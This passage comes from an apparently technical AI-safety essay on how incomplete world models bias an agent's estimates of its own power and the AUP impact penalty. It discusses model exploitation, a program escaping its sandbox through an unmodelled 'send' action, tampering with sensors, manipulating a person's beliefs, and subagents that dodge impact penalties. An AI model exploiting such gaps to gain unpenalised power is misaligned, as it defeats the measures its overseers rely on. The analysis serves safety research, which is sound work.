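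Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses $q_1$ and $q_2$ by $q_1(x)/q_2(x)$ at each observation $x$. Over $n$ independent observations, the log odds therefore change by a sum of $n$ terms. By the law of large numbers, this sum is close to $n$ times the difference between the two divergences, so the odds in favour of the closer hypothesis grow exponentially with $n$.

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.7. Their divergences from the truth are 0.223 and 0.087, respectively. In 100 typical tosses, with 50 heads, the odds for 0.7 grow by a factor of $(0.7 \times 0.3)^{50}/(0.2 \times 0.8)^{50}$, or about 800,000. An agent that began with even odds is now almost certain of a false hypothesis. If it had begun with odds of a million to one against 0.7, it would have needed about 100 more tosses to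 become equally certain.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the agent's probability concentrates on the set of hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. If the truth is in the class, this set contains only the truth. Otherwise the set may contain several hypotheses, and it depends on the truth, the model and which hypotheses the prior allows. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to classes that a finite list of parameters cannot describe and gave conditions that determine how fast the probability concentrates.

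The hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence may not be the one whose probability is numerically closest. If the true probability of an event is 0.1, a hypothesis of 0.01 is off by 0.09 and a hypothesis of 0.2 is off by 0.10. But their divergences are 0.145 and 0.037, so the agent settles on 0.2. A hypothesis that gives an event a probability near zero incurs a large loss every time the event occurs.

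### Beliefs that never settle

When two hypotheses fit equally well, the agent may never settle on either. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, mention an agent that watches a fair coin but allows only 1/4 and 3/4 as the probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds for 3/4 by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up. After 10,000 tosses, the difference between heads and tails is typically around 100, which makes the agent nearly certain of one hypothesis. But the difference returns to zero infinitely often, so the agent keeps changing its mind. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* treats this tendency to confirm a false model as an unattractive feature of Bayesian inference in science. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which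 beliefs settle on a single hypothesis, whether or not it is true.

Beliefs can also fail to settle in a class with no ties if the observations follow a pattern that changes over time. An agent might assume that a coin has a fixed bias and consider every bias equally likely at first. It then predicts the next toss by *Laplace's rule*, which gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the estimate converges to 1/2, which is the right frequency, but someone who noticed the pattern could predict every toss.

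If the runs double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), the rule gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads and close to 1/3 at the end of every run of tails. The swings never shrink, and each lasts about twice as long as the one before. If heads meant that one of the agent's actions had worked, the agent's estimate of its own influence would swing in the same way, and the auditor could predict only its range.

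### A lever that works when a light is on

In most cases of interest, the agent's beliefs settle on a value that fits the data well but is a poor description of the agent's abilities. Suppose a lever works exactly when a light is on, and the light is on with probability 0.1 at each step, independently of everything else. Every model in the agent's class ignores the light and gives the lever a fixed probability $\theta$ of working.

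If the agent pulls without regard to the light, one pull in ten succeeds. The divergence of the hypothesis $\theta$ from the truth, averaged over lit and unlit pulls, is

$$0.1\ln\frac{1}{\theta} + 0.9\ln\frac{1}{1-\theta},$$

which is smallest at $\theta = 0.1$. After 1,000 pulls an agent that started with a uniform prior puts about 95% of its probability within 0.02 of that value, and after 100,000 pulls within 0.002. More data makes it surer that a pull succeeds one time in ten, but an agent that looked at the light first could succeed on every pull.

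The effect on the power estimate depends on the measure and on how pulling is penalized or limited. If the agent can pull at every step without penalty and each success gives a reward of 1, the omission doesn't change average attainable utility, because pulling at every step includes pulling at every lit step. Now suppose the agent has learned the 10% success rate from pulls without penalty and has one pull left. Waiting brings no advantage in its model, so it estimates an attainable utility of 0.1. In reality it can wait for the light. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value $x$ before the agent sees whether the light is on satisfies $x = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9x$, which gives about 0.53.

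The empowerment calculated from the agent's model is wrong at every step. With success or failure as the sensor reading, the model gives a one-step empowerment of about 0.055 bits whether the light is on or off. The true value is 1 bit when the light is on and 0 bits when it is off.

The 10% figure also depends on when the agent pulls. If an operator who watches the light prompts the agent so that half of its pulls fall on lit steps, the agent becomes as sure of 50% as it was of 10%. The lever and the model class are the same in both cases, so to predict what an agent will learn, an auditor must also know how it will behave.

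### Learning from one's own actions

Behaviour in turn depends on what the agent has learned. Esponda and Pouzo, who are economists, study this loop in a Markov decision process where the agent is uncertain about the transition probabilities. Let $T$ be the true transition function and $T_\theta$ the one in the agent's model with parameter $\theta$. Let $m(s,a)$ be the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Their measure of distance weights each divergence by that fraction:

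$$K(m,\theta) = \sum_{s,a} m(s,a)\,\text{KL}\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

A policy and a set of frequencies $m$ form a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if some belief about $\theta$ makes all of the following hold:

- the policy is optimal if the agent holds that belief fixed;
- the belief gives positive probability only to the values of $\theta$ that minimise $K(m,\theta)$;
- following the policy in the true environment reproduces the frequencies $m$.

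One of their examples closely resembles the lever. A seller chooses between a low and a high price. A sale in one period makes a sale in the next more likely, but in the seller's model the chance of a sale depends only on the price. In an illustration with invented numbers, the prices are 1 and 1.4. After a sale, the next customer buys with probability 0.8 at the low price and 0.7 at the high one. After a period without a sale, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2.

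A seller who nearly always charges the low price makes a sale in 71% of periods and earns 0.71 per period. When it occasionally tries the high price, it makes a sale 56% of the time and earns 0.78, so it raises the price. Once it usually charges the high price, fewer periods follow a sale, so it makes a sale at that price only 40% of the time and earns 0.56. Trying the low price then earns 0.62, so the seller lowers the price again. The seller keeps trying both prices in only one steady state, where it charges the high price in about 61% of periods and earns an average of 0.665 at either price.

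In that state the seller believes that it can earn at most 0.665 per period. It could earn 0.80 by charging the high price only after a sale, or 0.71 by always charging the low price. Its model can describe the second policy but undervalues it, because the model leaves out the effect of today's price on tomorrow's demand.

Errors of this kind can reinforce themselves. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker doesn't realise that employers dismiss people at the same times that offers are scarce. Suppose people who have turned down a job get a new offer half the time, but people who have just lost one get an offer only 20% of the time. The worker doesn't distinguish the two cases, so her estimate falls somewhere in between. A lower estimate makes her more willing to accept poor jobs, so more of her unemployment follows a dismissal and her estimate falls further. She ends up accepting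 wages that are too low.

### Actions the agent never tries

If the agent never takes an action in some state, $m(s,a)$ is zero there and the action drops out of the distance, so all beliefs about its effects in that state fit equally well. Esponda and Pouzo point out that the seller can therefore get stuck at the low price. If it believes the high price never sells, it never charges that price, and no observation contradicts the belief. Their stricter notion, *perfect* Berk–Nash equilibrium, keeps only outcomes that persist when the agent experiments a little, which excludes this one.

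The program in H is in the same position if its class contains both models of "send" but it never sends and sees no reports from others. Experimenting would correct this kind of wrong belief. The seller who ignores past sales, by contrast, tries both prices indefinitely and still misjudges them.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists if states and actions are finite, the parameters form a closed and bounded set on which the probabilities vary continuously, and every parameter can be approximated arbitrarily closely by parameters that allow everything that can really happen. The last condition excludes a program whose only model gives N probability zero, because if the program sent, it could observe something that is impossible under its model. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the result to infinite state spaces, where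 a process may have no stable long-run frequencies, in which case no equilibrium exists.

An agent may not reach an equilibrium even if one exists. Esponda and Pouzo show that if the policy and the frequencies of a sufficiently impatient Bayesian agent converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. For a more patient agent, the proof also assumes *exhaustive learning*, which means that the agent expects no action to change its beliefs.

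The reason for the extra assumption bears directly on how to calculate power. In the example, a hidden variable is 0 or 1, and the agent thinks both equally likely. It can take a safe payoff of 2/3 now, or pay 1/3 for the chance to invest next period. Next period's state will reveal the hidden variable, and the agent will learn that the risky investment pays nothing, whichever value the variable has. If the agent ignores what it will learn, it values the risky investment at 1.5 and the chance to invest at $-1/3 + 0.9 \times 1.5$, or about 1.02. If it takes this into account, it plans to make a safe investment worth 2/3, and the chance is worth only about 0.27.

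Averaging an agent's models into one fixed transition function and computing attainable utility from it can give a figure the agent would not expect to reach. The mixture that Veness and colleagues use avoids this problem because it updates the models' weights along every imagined history.

### Can the agent find a missing action?

The model class has stayed fixed so far, but an agent might suspect that its class is missing something and search for it. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, work out when such a search succeeds if the missing item is an action. At first, their agent knows only some of the actions available in each state. It also has an extra action, *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action. An agent that doesn't realise it is unaware of anything has no reason to explore and plans without the missing actions.

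The *discovery probability* $D(j,t)$ measures how hard the search is. It is the chance that the $t$-th attempt to explore a state reveals a new action, given that $j$ actions remain undiscovered and the previous $t-1$ attempts found nothing. The theory assumes that $D$ does not fall as $j$ rises. How $D$ varies with $t$ depends on the search. It rises for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because each failure leaves less surface to check. It is constant for random trials in a fixed space of possible actions, and it falls for a mathematician who increasingly doubts that a proof exists the longer she looks.

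Whether the agent can learn to act nearly optimally depends on the total $\sum_t D(1,t)$. In Halpern and colleagues' own example there is one state, one known action and one missing action that pays more, and $D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)^2$. The probability of having found nothing after $n$ attempts is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\Big) = \frac{n+2}{2(n+1)},$$

which falls towards 1/2 and never reaches it. However long the agent searches, it has less than an even chance of finding the action. This holds even though the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and knows what it pays. It can calculate its attainable utility correctly and still have no reliable way to attain it.

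With $D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)$, the corresponding product is $1/(n+1)$, which tends to zero, so the agent eventually finds the action. It needs 99 attempts for a 99% chance of finding it and 999 for a 99.9% chance. The table compares these with two other cases, chosen here to illustrate the theorems.

| $D(1,t)$ | Total over $n$ attempts | Chance of still missing the action | Learning to act nearly optimally |
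|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | stays below 0.645 | falls towards 1/2 | no algorithm can guarantee it |
| $1/\big((t+1)\ln(t+1)\big)$ | grows like $\ln\ln n$ | falls roughly as $1/\ln n$ | possible, in exponential time |
| $1/(t+1)$ | grows like $\ln n$ | $1/(n+1)$ | possible, in polynomial time |
| 0.01 | $0.01n$ | $0.99^n$ | possible, in polynomial time |

If $D(1,t)$ is always below 1 and its total is finite, then no algorithm can come within some fixed distance of the optimal reward in every environment compatible with what the agent knows. The theorem assumes that some actions are undiscovered, that the highest possible reward exceeds what the known actions can earn, and that there are at least two states. (With a single state, $D(j,t)$ replaces $D(1,t)$, where $j$ is the number of missing actions.) If the total is infinite, such an algorithm exists. It runs in polynomial time if the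 total over $n$ attempts is at least $m_1 \ln n + m_2$ for some constants $m_1 > 0$ and $m_2$, and in exponential time if the total is at least $m_1\ln(\ln n + 1) + m_2$. Halpern and colleagues also prove nearly matching lower bounds, so a cleverer algorithm would not help much where the total grows only as fast as $\ln\ln n$. In the second row of the table, halving the chance of missing the action requires roughly squaring the number of attempts.

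### R-MAX and URMAX

The algorithm extends R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz designed for agents that know all their actions but not what the actions do. Until an R-MAX agent has tried an action often enough in a given state, the agent optimistically assumes that the action leads to an imaginary state with the highest possible reward forever. It plans as if its model were true, so it either earns close to the best possible reward or soon tries something unfamiliar. After enough trials, it replaces the optimistic assumption with the frequencies it has observed.

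URMAX adds the explore action. For $N$ states and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the agent takes this action $K_0$ times in each state and then stops exploring there. $K_0$ is the smallest number of attempts for which the sum of $D(1,t)$ reaches $\ln(4N/\delta)$. If any actions remain undiscovered in a state, this gives the agent a probability of at least $1 - \delta/(4N)$ of finding one. With one state and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is 4.38. If $D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)$, $K_0$ is 121. If $D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)^2$, the sum never exceeds 0.645, so no $K_0$ exists.

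The agent doesn't have to know how many states and actions there are, or how high rewards can go. It guesses, and starts again with larger guesses if it finds more than it allowed for. It never stops raising the guesses, but between increases it follows its current best policy for long enough that the further testing lowers its average reward only slightly. Learning in "polynomial time" can still take a long time. With two states, a highest reward of 1, an allowed error of 0.1 and the shortest possible planning horizon, the formula requires 512,001 trials of each ordinary action in each state.

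URMAX takes the function $D$ as an input, and it's hard to see where a designer would get it. Whether the total is finite depends on how $D$ behaves over infinitely many attempts, so no finite record of searches can settle it. The number of missing actions, $j$, can matter too. In one example, Halpern and colleagues drop their assumption about $j$ and set $D(j,t) = 1/(t+j)$, so that each discovery is less likely when more actions are missing. If the number missing is nine times the number of attempts so far, the agent has a 90% chance of having found nothing. The agent can work out when to stop if it has an upper limit on the number of actions, but otherwise it may be missing almost all of them.

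Exploring is harmless in this theory, but testing a newly found action may not be. If the program in H discovered "send", R-MAX's optimism would make it send to learn what happens, and there is no way back from N. A designer searching for routes this way needs to use a copy of the system with no real connection to the outside.

The other limit is that the explore action finds only actions. R-MAX can also discover states by taking known actions and seeing where they lead, and it keeps separate counts for each combination of state and action, so it would quickly learn that the lever depends on the light if the light were part of the state. But if the designers left the light out, URMAX could explore forever without discovering that dependence, because no action is missing.

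### Checking the predictions

Some omissions from the model class can be detected in the data, but not by Bayes' rule, which only compares hypotheses with each other. A *predictive check* compares the best hypothesis's predictions with what happened. In the example of the fair coin, the agent is almost certain after 100 tosses that heads has probability 0.7. That hypothesis predicts about 70 heads, with a standard deviation of 4.6, but the agent saw 50. The same data that raised the odds to 800,000 to 1 are therefore more than four standard deviations from the hypothesis's prediction.

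A check detects only the kind of misfit it tests for. The agent with the lever expects 10 successes in 100 pulls and sees 10, so a check on the overall rate detects no problem. A check that separates lit from unlit pulls finds 10 successes in 10 lit pulls, which would have a probability of $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion, if the light were irrelevant. Similarly, the frequency of heads does not reveal that a coin strictly alternates, but the number of changes from one toss to the next does.

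The auditor doesn't know in advance which variable matters, so has to try many. Testing 1,000 irrelevant variables at the 1% level produces about ten false alarms, so the threshold must be stricter. The light would pass even a stricter threshold, because one in ten billion multiplied by 1,000 tests is still one in ten million. Weaker effects would need far more data. For estimates of power, the most useful checks split the results of an action by everything the agent could have observed before acting, since these can show that the agent could have chosen better times to act.

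If the agent has no sensor for the light, and the light comes on independently at each step, no check on the agent's own data can distinguish its successes from chance. If the light stays on for long stretches, the successes come in clusters, which a check for runs can detect. Checks on past data also give no information about actions the agent has not taken. For the program in H, they can only confirm that doing nothing leaves it in H, so an auditor would have to try "send" in an isolated copy or rely on an independent description of the network.

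An ordinary Bayesian agent cannot act on a failed check, because all its probability is already on the hypotheses that failed. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, observe that a real inquirer would look for new hypotheses only when the current ones fit badly. A rule for when to look must balance the risk of keeping poor hypotheses against the risk of admitting false ones. They set that problem aside and study how the agent learns once someone has supplied a new hypothesis.

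### Adding a hypothesis midway

Bayes' rule does not determine what probability an agent should give a new hypothesis. The philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed an *open-minded Bayesianism* to address this. Some versions use a *catch-all*, a hypothesis that stands for everything nobody has formulated yet. In the "silent" version, the agent reasons as though its current hypotheses were the only ones. When a new one arrives, the agent can give it any probability and scales down the rest in proportion. In the "hybrid" version, the agent reasons the same way between arrivals, but it takes each new hypothesis's prior from a limited reserve set aside for the catch-all.

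If the truth is among the hypotheses and only finitely many more arrive, the predictions of every version of the agent converge to the true probabilities, because after the last arrival the agent is an ordinary Bayesian that gives the truth positive probability. But Sterkenburg and de Heide show that an endless stream of false hypotheses can prevent convergence even after the true one has arrived. Suppose each observation is 1 with probability 0.9, and new hypotheses keep arriving that assign probability 1 to the next observation being 0. If the silent agent gives each new hypothesis slightly more than a tenth of its probability, its prediction for 0 rises above the correct 0.1 by a fixed amount infinitely often.

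The limited reserve does not solve this problem, because people devise new hypotheses after seeing the old data and can make them fit it perfectly. After ten typical observations in this example, the true hypothesis gives the observed sequence a probability of about 0.039, while a hypothesis made to fit gives it a probability of 1. A prior of only 1/200 on the fitted hypothesis then becomes a posterior of more than 1/10. Even if each new hypothesis gets half the prior of the one before, its perfect fit can outweigh its small prior if the wait between arrivals is long enough, and the agent's predictions then never converge.

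It is hard to tell a good new hypothesis from a bad one by past data. After 100 pulls of the lever and 10 successes, someone suggests that the lever works exactly when the light is on. This hypothesis fits the record over a hundred trillion times better than a fixed 10% chance of success does, but so does the hypothesis that the lever works on those ten pulls and never again.

Sterkenburg and de Heide propose giving a new hypothesis no credit for fitting past evidence. As de Heide (2021) summarises it in *Bayesian learning*, the "forward-looking" agent limits the priors of new hypotheses and treats each one as if it had given the old evidence the same probability that the agent itself did. A version of the convergence guarantee then holds, but a true hypothesis can gain support only from new data. In the lever example, it needs little. If the light hypothesis starts at 1% and the agent keeps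 pulling at random, the hypothesis reaches even odds with the fixed-10% hypothesis after about 14 typical pulls and 99% after about 28. If the agent waits for the light, two lit pulls are enough to reach even odds. The hypothesis that lists the ten lucky pulls fails at the next success.

The catch-all cannot replace the missing model in the meantime, because a hypothesis nobody has formulated has no transition probabilities. Without them, the agent cannot compute an attainable utility for the hypothesis, however much weight it has. (A model can leave some probabilities open if the agent uses a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions used together in place of a single one.) If engineers give the program in H the model in which "send" leads to N, with a weight of 0.01 from the reserve, the estimated penalty for sending becomes 0.081, and evidence can then raise it.

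## Deciding whether the estimate is too low or too high

Until someone adds the missing hypothesis, the agent has to estimate its power with the models it already has. An auditor who knows what those models leave out can sometimes prove that the estimate is too low or too high. The direction of the error depends on the kind of omission and on whether the estimate concerns the agent's level of power or the change one action makes to it. Examples without a cited source are again invented and use a discount factor of 0.9.

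### Missing actions

Suppose a model lists only some of the actions available in each state, but gives every listed action its true transition probabilities and has the true rewards. Write $\hat V^*_R(s)$ for attainable utility in the model, and let $\hat\pi$ be a policy that achieves it. Every action that $\hat\pi$ takes also exists in the true environment and has the same effects there, so $\hat\pi$ earns the same expected reward in both. The true attainable utility is the most that any policy can earn, and $\hat\pi$ is one of the candidates. Therefore

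$$\hat V^*_R(s) \le V^*_R(s) \quad \text{for every reward function } R.$$

To calculate POWER, we subtract $R(s)$ from these values, average over reward functions and multiply by a positive factor. $R(s)$ and the factor are the same for the model and the true environment, so the model's POWER is also either too low or correct, provided both calculations use the same distribution of rewards for the states they share. In the earlier example of an agent that can move permanently to a neighbouring state, a model that omits the move gives a POWER of 1/2 instead of 2/3.

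The same argument works for other ways of adding up reward, such as the long-run average that Halpern and colleagues use to judge a policy. Each action their agent discovers gives it more policies to choose from, so the best average it can reach never falls.

The program in H does not quite fit the theorem, because its model includes "send" but is wrong about what that action does. But the proof only requires that, for each reward function, at least one best policy uses only correctly modelled actions. The no-op is correctly modelled, and in the model no policy does better than repeating it forever, so the estimate is still too low.

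This extension covers a common way of defining actions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) uses an action set containing every command the agent could send to any device that might exist, and real devices ignore commands addressed to absent ones. The set is missing no commands, but a model may still treat a real device as absent. If the model is otherwise correct, it understates attainable utility, because in the model a command to that device gains nothing over the no-op.

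The result fails if the model leaves out something that other people can do to the agent. Suppose there is no network, and the model omits an operator who switches the program off with probability 0.1 after each step. The model still gives an attainable utility of 10. The true value satisfies $V = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.9V$, which gives 5.26, so the true POWER is 0.47, while the model gives 1. The model includes all the program's actions but is wrong about what happens after each of them. If a model omits both the operator and some of the program's own actions, the first omission raises the estimate and the second lowers it, and an auditor can't tell which effect is larger without estimating both.

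### Merged outcomes and empowerment

Empowerment has a similar one-sided result for models that lump outcomes together. Let $S$ be the sensor reading that follows the agent's actions $A$, and let $f(S)$ be the coarser outcome in the model. For any fixed probabilities of the actions, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(A;S) = I(A;f(S)) + I(A;S\mid f(S)) \ge I(A;f(S)).$$

The last term is the information about the actions that remains in the reading once the coarse outcome is known. It can't be negative, so $I(A;S)$ is at least $I(A;f(S))$. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, by which no processing of a reading can add information about what caused it. When the action probabilities maximise $I(A;f(S))$, it equals the empowerment in the model. The true empowerment is at least $I(A;S)$ for those same probabilities, so it is at least the empowerment in the model.

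Suppose four actions turn a dial to four different positions, and the agent's sensor can tell them all apart. If the model distinguishes only the left half of the dial from the right half, it gives an empowerment of 1 bit. The true empowerment is 2 bits, and the missing bit is the position within each half. Leaving out actions has the same effect as setting their probabilities to zero, so it can't raise empowerment either. Many agents save computation by calculating only a variational lower bound on the information, which understates empowerment further.

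The inequality assumes that the model predicts the coarse outcomes correctly. This assumption fails for the program that needs a password to send, because its model merges the states with and without the password. The model assigns "send" a success probability of one half. If the sensor registers only whether the program is in H or N, empowerment over one step is 0.32 bits in the model. The true value is 1 bit with the password and 0 bits without it, so the estimate is too low in the first case and too high in the second. The same is true of the model's estimate of attainable utility.

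### Planning favours overestimated actions

Errors in the transition probabilities can raise or lower an action's estimated value, but their effects on attainable utility don't cancel. Suppose two actions are each worth 10, and the model values one at 13 and the other at 7. The errors average zero, but attainable utility in the model is 13 instead of 10, whichever action is overvalued, because the agent takes the one that looks better.

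In general, $\mathbb{E}[\max_a X_a] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a]$, where $X_a$ is a noisy estimate of the value of action $a$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the resulting error the optimizer's curse or maximization bias. In its example, an agent can go right, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode, or left, which also gives 0 but leads to a state with many actions. Each of those actions has a random reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Going left is therefore a mistake, but a learning algorithm may do it because some of those actions happened to give high rewards.

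Suppose there are ten such actions and the agent has tried each of them once. The highest reward it has seen averages about 1.44, so that is its average estimate of the left-hand state's attainable utility, although the true value is −0.1. After 100 tries of each action, the estimate still averages about 0.05, just enough to make left look better than right. A state with many barely tested actions will therefore tend to look more powerful than an equally good state that the agent knows well.

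More data eventually removes this kind of bias. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023), which studies decisions based on samples, traces the bias to Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a curved function to its value at the average. A misspecified model has a further bias that more data may not reduce. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where analysts fit a straight line to the outcomes of randomly assigned treatments. The line is as accurate as one likes on the historical data, and the analysts test it on held-out data, but it still predicts a large benefit from the treatment it ranks highest, which actually has none.

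In a simple version, suppose the dose $t$ ranges from 0 to 1 and the benefit equals the dose up to 0.999 and is zero above that. The best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of about 0.997 and a mean squared error of only 0.001. Its predicted benefit is highest at a dose of 1, where it predicts 0.997 but the true benefit is zero. Hardly any of the data come from doses that high, so a large error there barely raises the average error. Like the analysts, an agent that estimates attainable utility searches a model for the most rewarding plan and reports the reward that the model predicts.

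Researchers who train agents inside learned models call this *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (2026) describes a policy that finds transitions the model misestimates and uses them to get high returns that don't carry over to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that learned models are uncertain where data are scarce, and that an agent that plans only in the model cannot correct mistakes through trial and error.

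Measurements of the size of the problem are mixed. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the model's predicted return for each executed plan with the actual return. Every planner tested was too optimistic, by 2.05 to 2.19 at a planning horizon of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30. But the researchers had fitted the value estimate to the upper part of the range of returns, which produces optimism by design. They found no evidence that their planner, which combines gradient-based optimisation with sampling, exploited the model more than sampling alone did. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-link arm swings itself upright. It suggests that the differences were small because the agent predicted only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step.

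Neither safeguard helps much with estimating power. Attainable utility with a discount factor near 1 depends on the distant future. And an agent usually doesn't pursue the auxiliary rewards, so it never sees its plans for them fail and never has to replan. An optimistic estimate of what it could achieve for an auxiliary reward can therefore last indefinitely.

### Discounting uncertain predictions

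Holtman's paper is about agents that accept correction, but it also proposes that an agent with an imperfect world model estimate how uncertain its prediction is for each action it considers. If the uncertainty is high, the agent should discount the action's utility. Holtman argues that without this discount, the agent has an incentive to find and exploit prediction noise in the weak parts of its model.

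The proposal doesn't specify a formula. One possibility is to subtract twice the standard error from each estimated value. For the ten actions the agent has tried once each, this lowers the best estimate from 1.44 to −0.56, and the agent correctly goes right. For the straight-line model of doses, the discount works only if the agent's measure of uncertainty allows for the line itself being wrong. The usual standard error is calculated as if the line were right, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

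The effect of a discount also depends on where it is applied. Holtman applies it to the utility that the agent maximises, where pessimism makes the agent careful. Applying it to attainable utility in a power penalty can make the agent reckless. Suppose an action seems to raise attainable utility by 8, with a standard error of 3. Subtracting two standard errors puts the gain at 2, so the agent receives a small penalty for what may be a large gain in power. A cautious penalty would add two standard errors and use 14.

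The discount changes nothing in either place for the program in H. Every model in its class predicts that "send" has no effect, so the program has no uncertainty to discount.

### The AUP penalty is a difference

If a model omits actions but is exact about the rest, the auditor knows that its estimate of every attainable utility is too low. The AUP penalty could still be too low or too high, because it compares two attainable utilities and the model may understate one of them more than the other.

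Suppose the program is in a start state with an auxiliary reward of 0. Its action "move" leads to state A, which pays 2 a step, and the no-op leads to state B, which pays 1 a step. In the model, the program then stays where it is for good, so A is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ and B is worth 10. In the true environment, a hidden action leads from both A and B to a state worth 100. The true values are

$$V^*(A) = 2 + 0.9 \times 100 = 92, \qquad V^*(B) = 1 + 0.9 \times 100 = 91.$$

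The model puts both levels far too low, but it overstates the difference between them as 10 instead of 1. The penalty for moving is this difference discounted by one step, so it is 9 in the model and 0.9 in reality. Because of the hidden action, it hardly matters whether the program starts from A or B.

To see what decides the direction, let $e(s) = V^*_R(s) - \hat V^*_R(s)$ be the amount by which the model understates state $s$. If an action leads to state $s_a$ and the no-op to $s_0$, and the model is right about both of these steps, then

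$$Q^*_R(s,a) - Q^*_R(s,\text{no-op}) = \hat Q^*_R(s,a) - \hat Q^*_R(s,\text{no-op}) + \gamma\,\big[e(s_a) - e(s_0)\big].$$

The theorem about missing actions guarantees that $e(s_a)$ and $e(s_0)$ are not negative, but it doesn't determine which is larger. In the example they are 72 and 81. The table shows how the answer changes if the hidden action is available in only one of the states.

| Hidden action available in | True $V^*(A)$ | True $V^*(B)$ | Penalty in the model | True penalty |
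|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 92 | 91 | 9 | 0.9 |
| A only | 92 | 10 | 9 | 73.8 |
| B only | 20 | 91 | 9 | 63.9 |

If only B has the hidden action, the program loses most of its power by moving to A, but the model counts the move as a gain. The AUP penalty hides this difference in sign because it uses the absolute value. If a designer penalised only gains, the true penalty in that row would be zero and the model's would still be 9. For the program in H, by contrast, the model understated the penalty.

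Scaling can enlarge the error, because the agent divides the penalty by the no-op value, which the model also understates. With the hidden action in both states, the scaled penalty is $9/9 = 1$ in the model and $0.9/81.9$, or about 0.011, in reality. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the agent would not move for a task reward of 0.5, although moving barely changes its power. An overstated penalty makes the agent less useful rather than dangerous, but a designer who lowers $\lambda$ to compensate also weakens the penalty for actions that do increase its power.

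Noise also biases the estimate upward, again because of the absolute value. Suppose an action changes nothing, but the agent's estimates of the two values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average absolute difference is then about 1.13. Summed over thirty auxiliary rewards, the penalty for an action with no effect would average about 34 before scaling. If the errors are the same for the action and the no-op, they cancel and the penalty is correctly zero. An auditor therefore has to check how the errors in the two values are related, as well as how large they are.

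### Does the agent's ontology matter?

An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world. Turner has argued that AUP, as a concept, doesn't depend on whether that ontology is reasonable. Many earlier proposals to limit an agent's impact measured changes to the world, so designers had to decide which changes counted. For example, rearranging distant stars is a huge physical change that matters to nobody. An AUP agent instead considers its own abilities, so designers don't have to list the important objects.

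The argument is sound if the penalty depends on the agent's actual power. Turner defines the concept as a penalty on changes in power, separate from any particular formula, and acknowledges a remaining gap between the concept and its execution. But an agent can only calculate the penalty from a model, and the ontology determines which routes the model can include. In H, the program measures its own abilities exactly as the concept requires and still gets a penalty of zero.

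Turner has also guessed that inaccurate models are unlikely to allow a large impact in practice. He reasons that an agent with a terrible model would struggle to achieve anything big unless its designers put it near the means to do so. This is plausible for an agent whose model is bad everywhere. But the program in H has a model that is accurate except for one action, and the program is next to the network, so it can gain power without planning to.

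John Wentworth raised a related difficulty in a comment on Turner's *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019). An agent's utility is a function of variables in its world model, and those variables need not correspond to anything real. For example, some people believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. Suppose an AI system must preserve such a person's attainable utility. If this means the utility the person expects, the system can satisfy the requirement by convincing the person that the ghosts are happy. If it means the ghosts' actual happiness, there is nothing to preserve.

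TurnTrout agreed and added an example. A person driving towards a cliff would lower their estimate of what they can attain if they stopped to think, so a system that protects the estimate would distract them from thinking. He conceded that the formalisms "aren't quite right enough" to serve as an explicit objective. But he argued that the AUP method avoids the problem by penalising behaviour that would catastrophically disempower people, so the agent doesn't need to represent their utilities.

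That defence works better against Wentworth's objection about people's utilities than against the same objection about the agent's own. An auxiliary reward is also a function of variables in a model. If the program's model contains a second network that doesn't exist, an auxiliary reward for being on that network makes the estimate of the program's attainable utility too high. A designer can avoid imaginary objects by defining auxiliary rewards over sensor readings. The agent might then score well by tampering with the sensors, and changes that no sensor registers may go unpenalised.

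Turner and colleagues found that, in their gridworlds, AUP tended to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct reward function even when that function wasn't in the auxiliary set. This is evidence that AUP can work when the designer is wrong about which rewards matter, but not that it can work when the agent is wrong about where its actions lead.

### Subagents and a correct model

A power penalty can also be zero for a dangerous action even when the model is perfect. Stuart Armstrong's 2020 forum post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes how this can happen. A robot in a gridworld must reach a blue button. It receives an auxiliary reward the first time any robot steps on a red button, so its attainable utility depends on how many steps away the red button is. The robot can also assemble a second robot, the subagent, from nearby parts.

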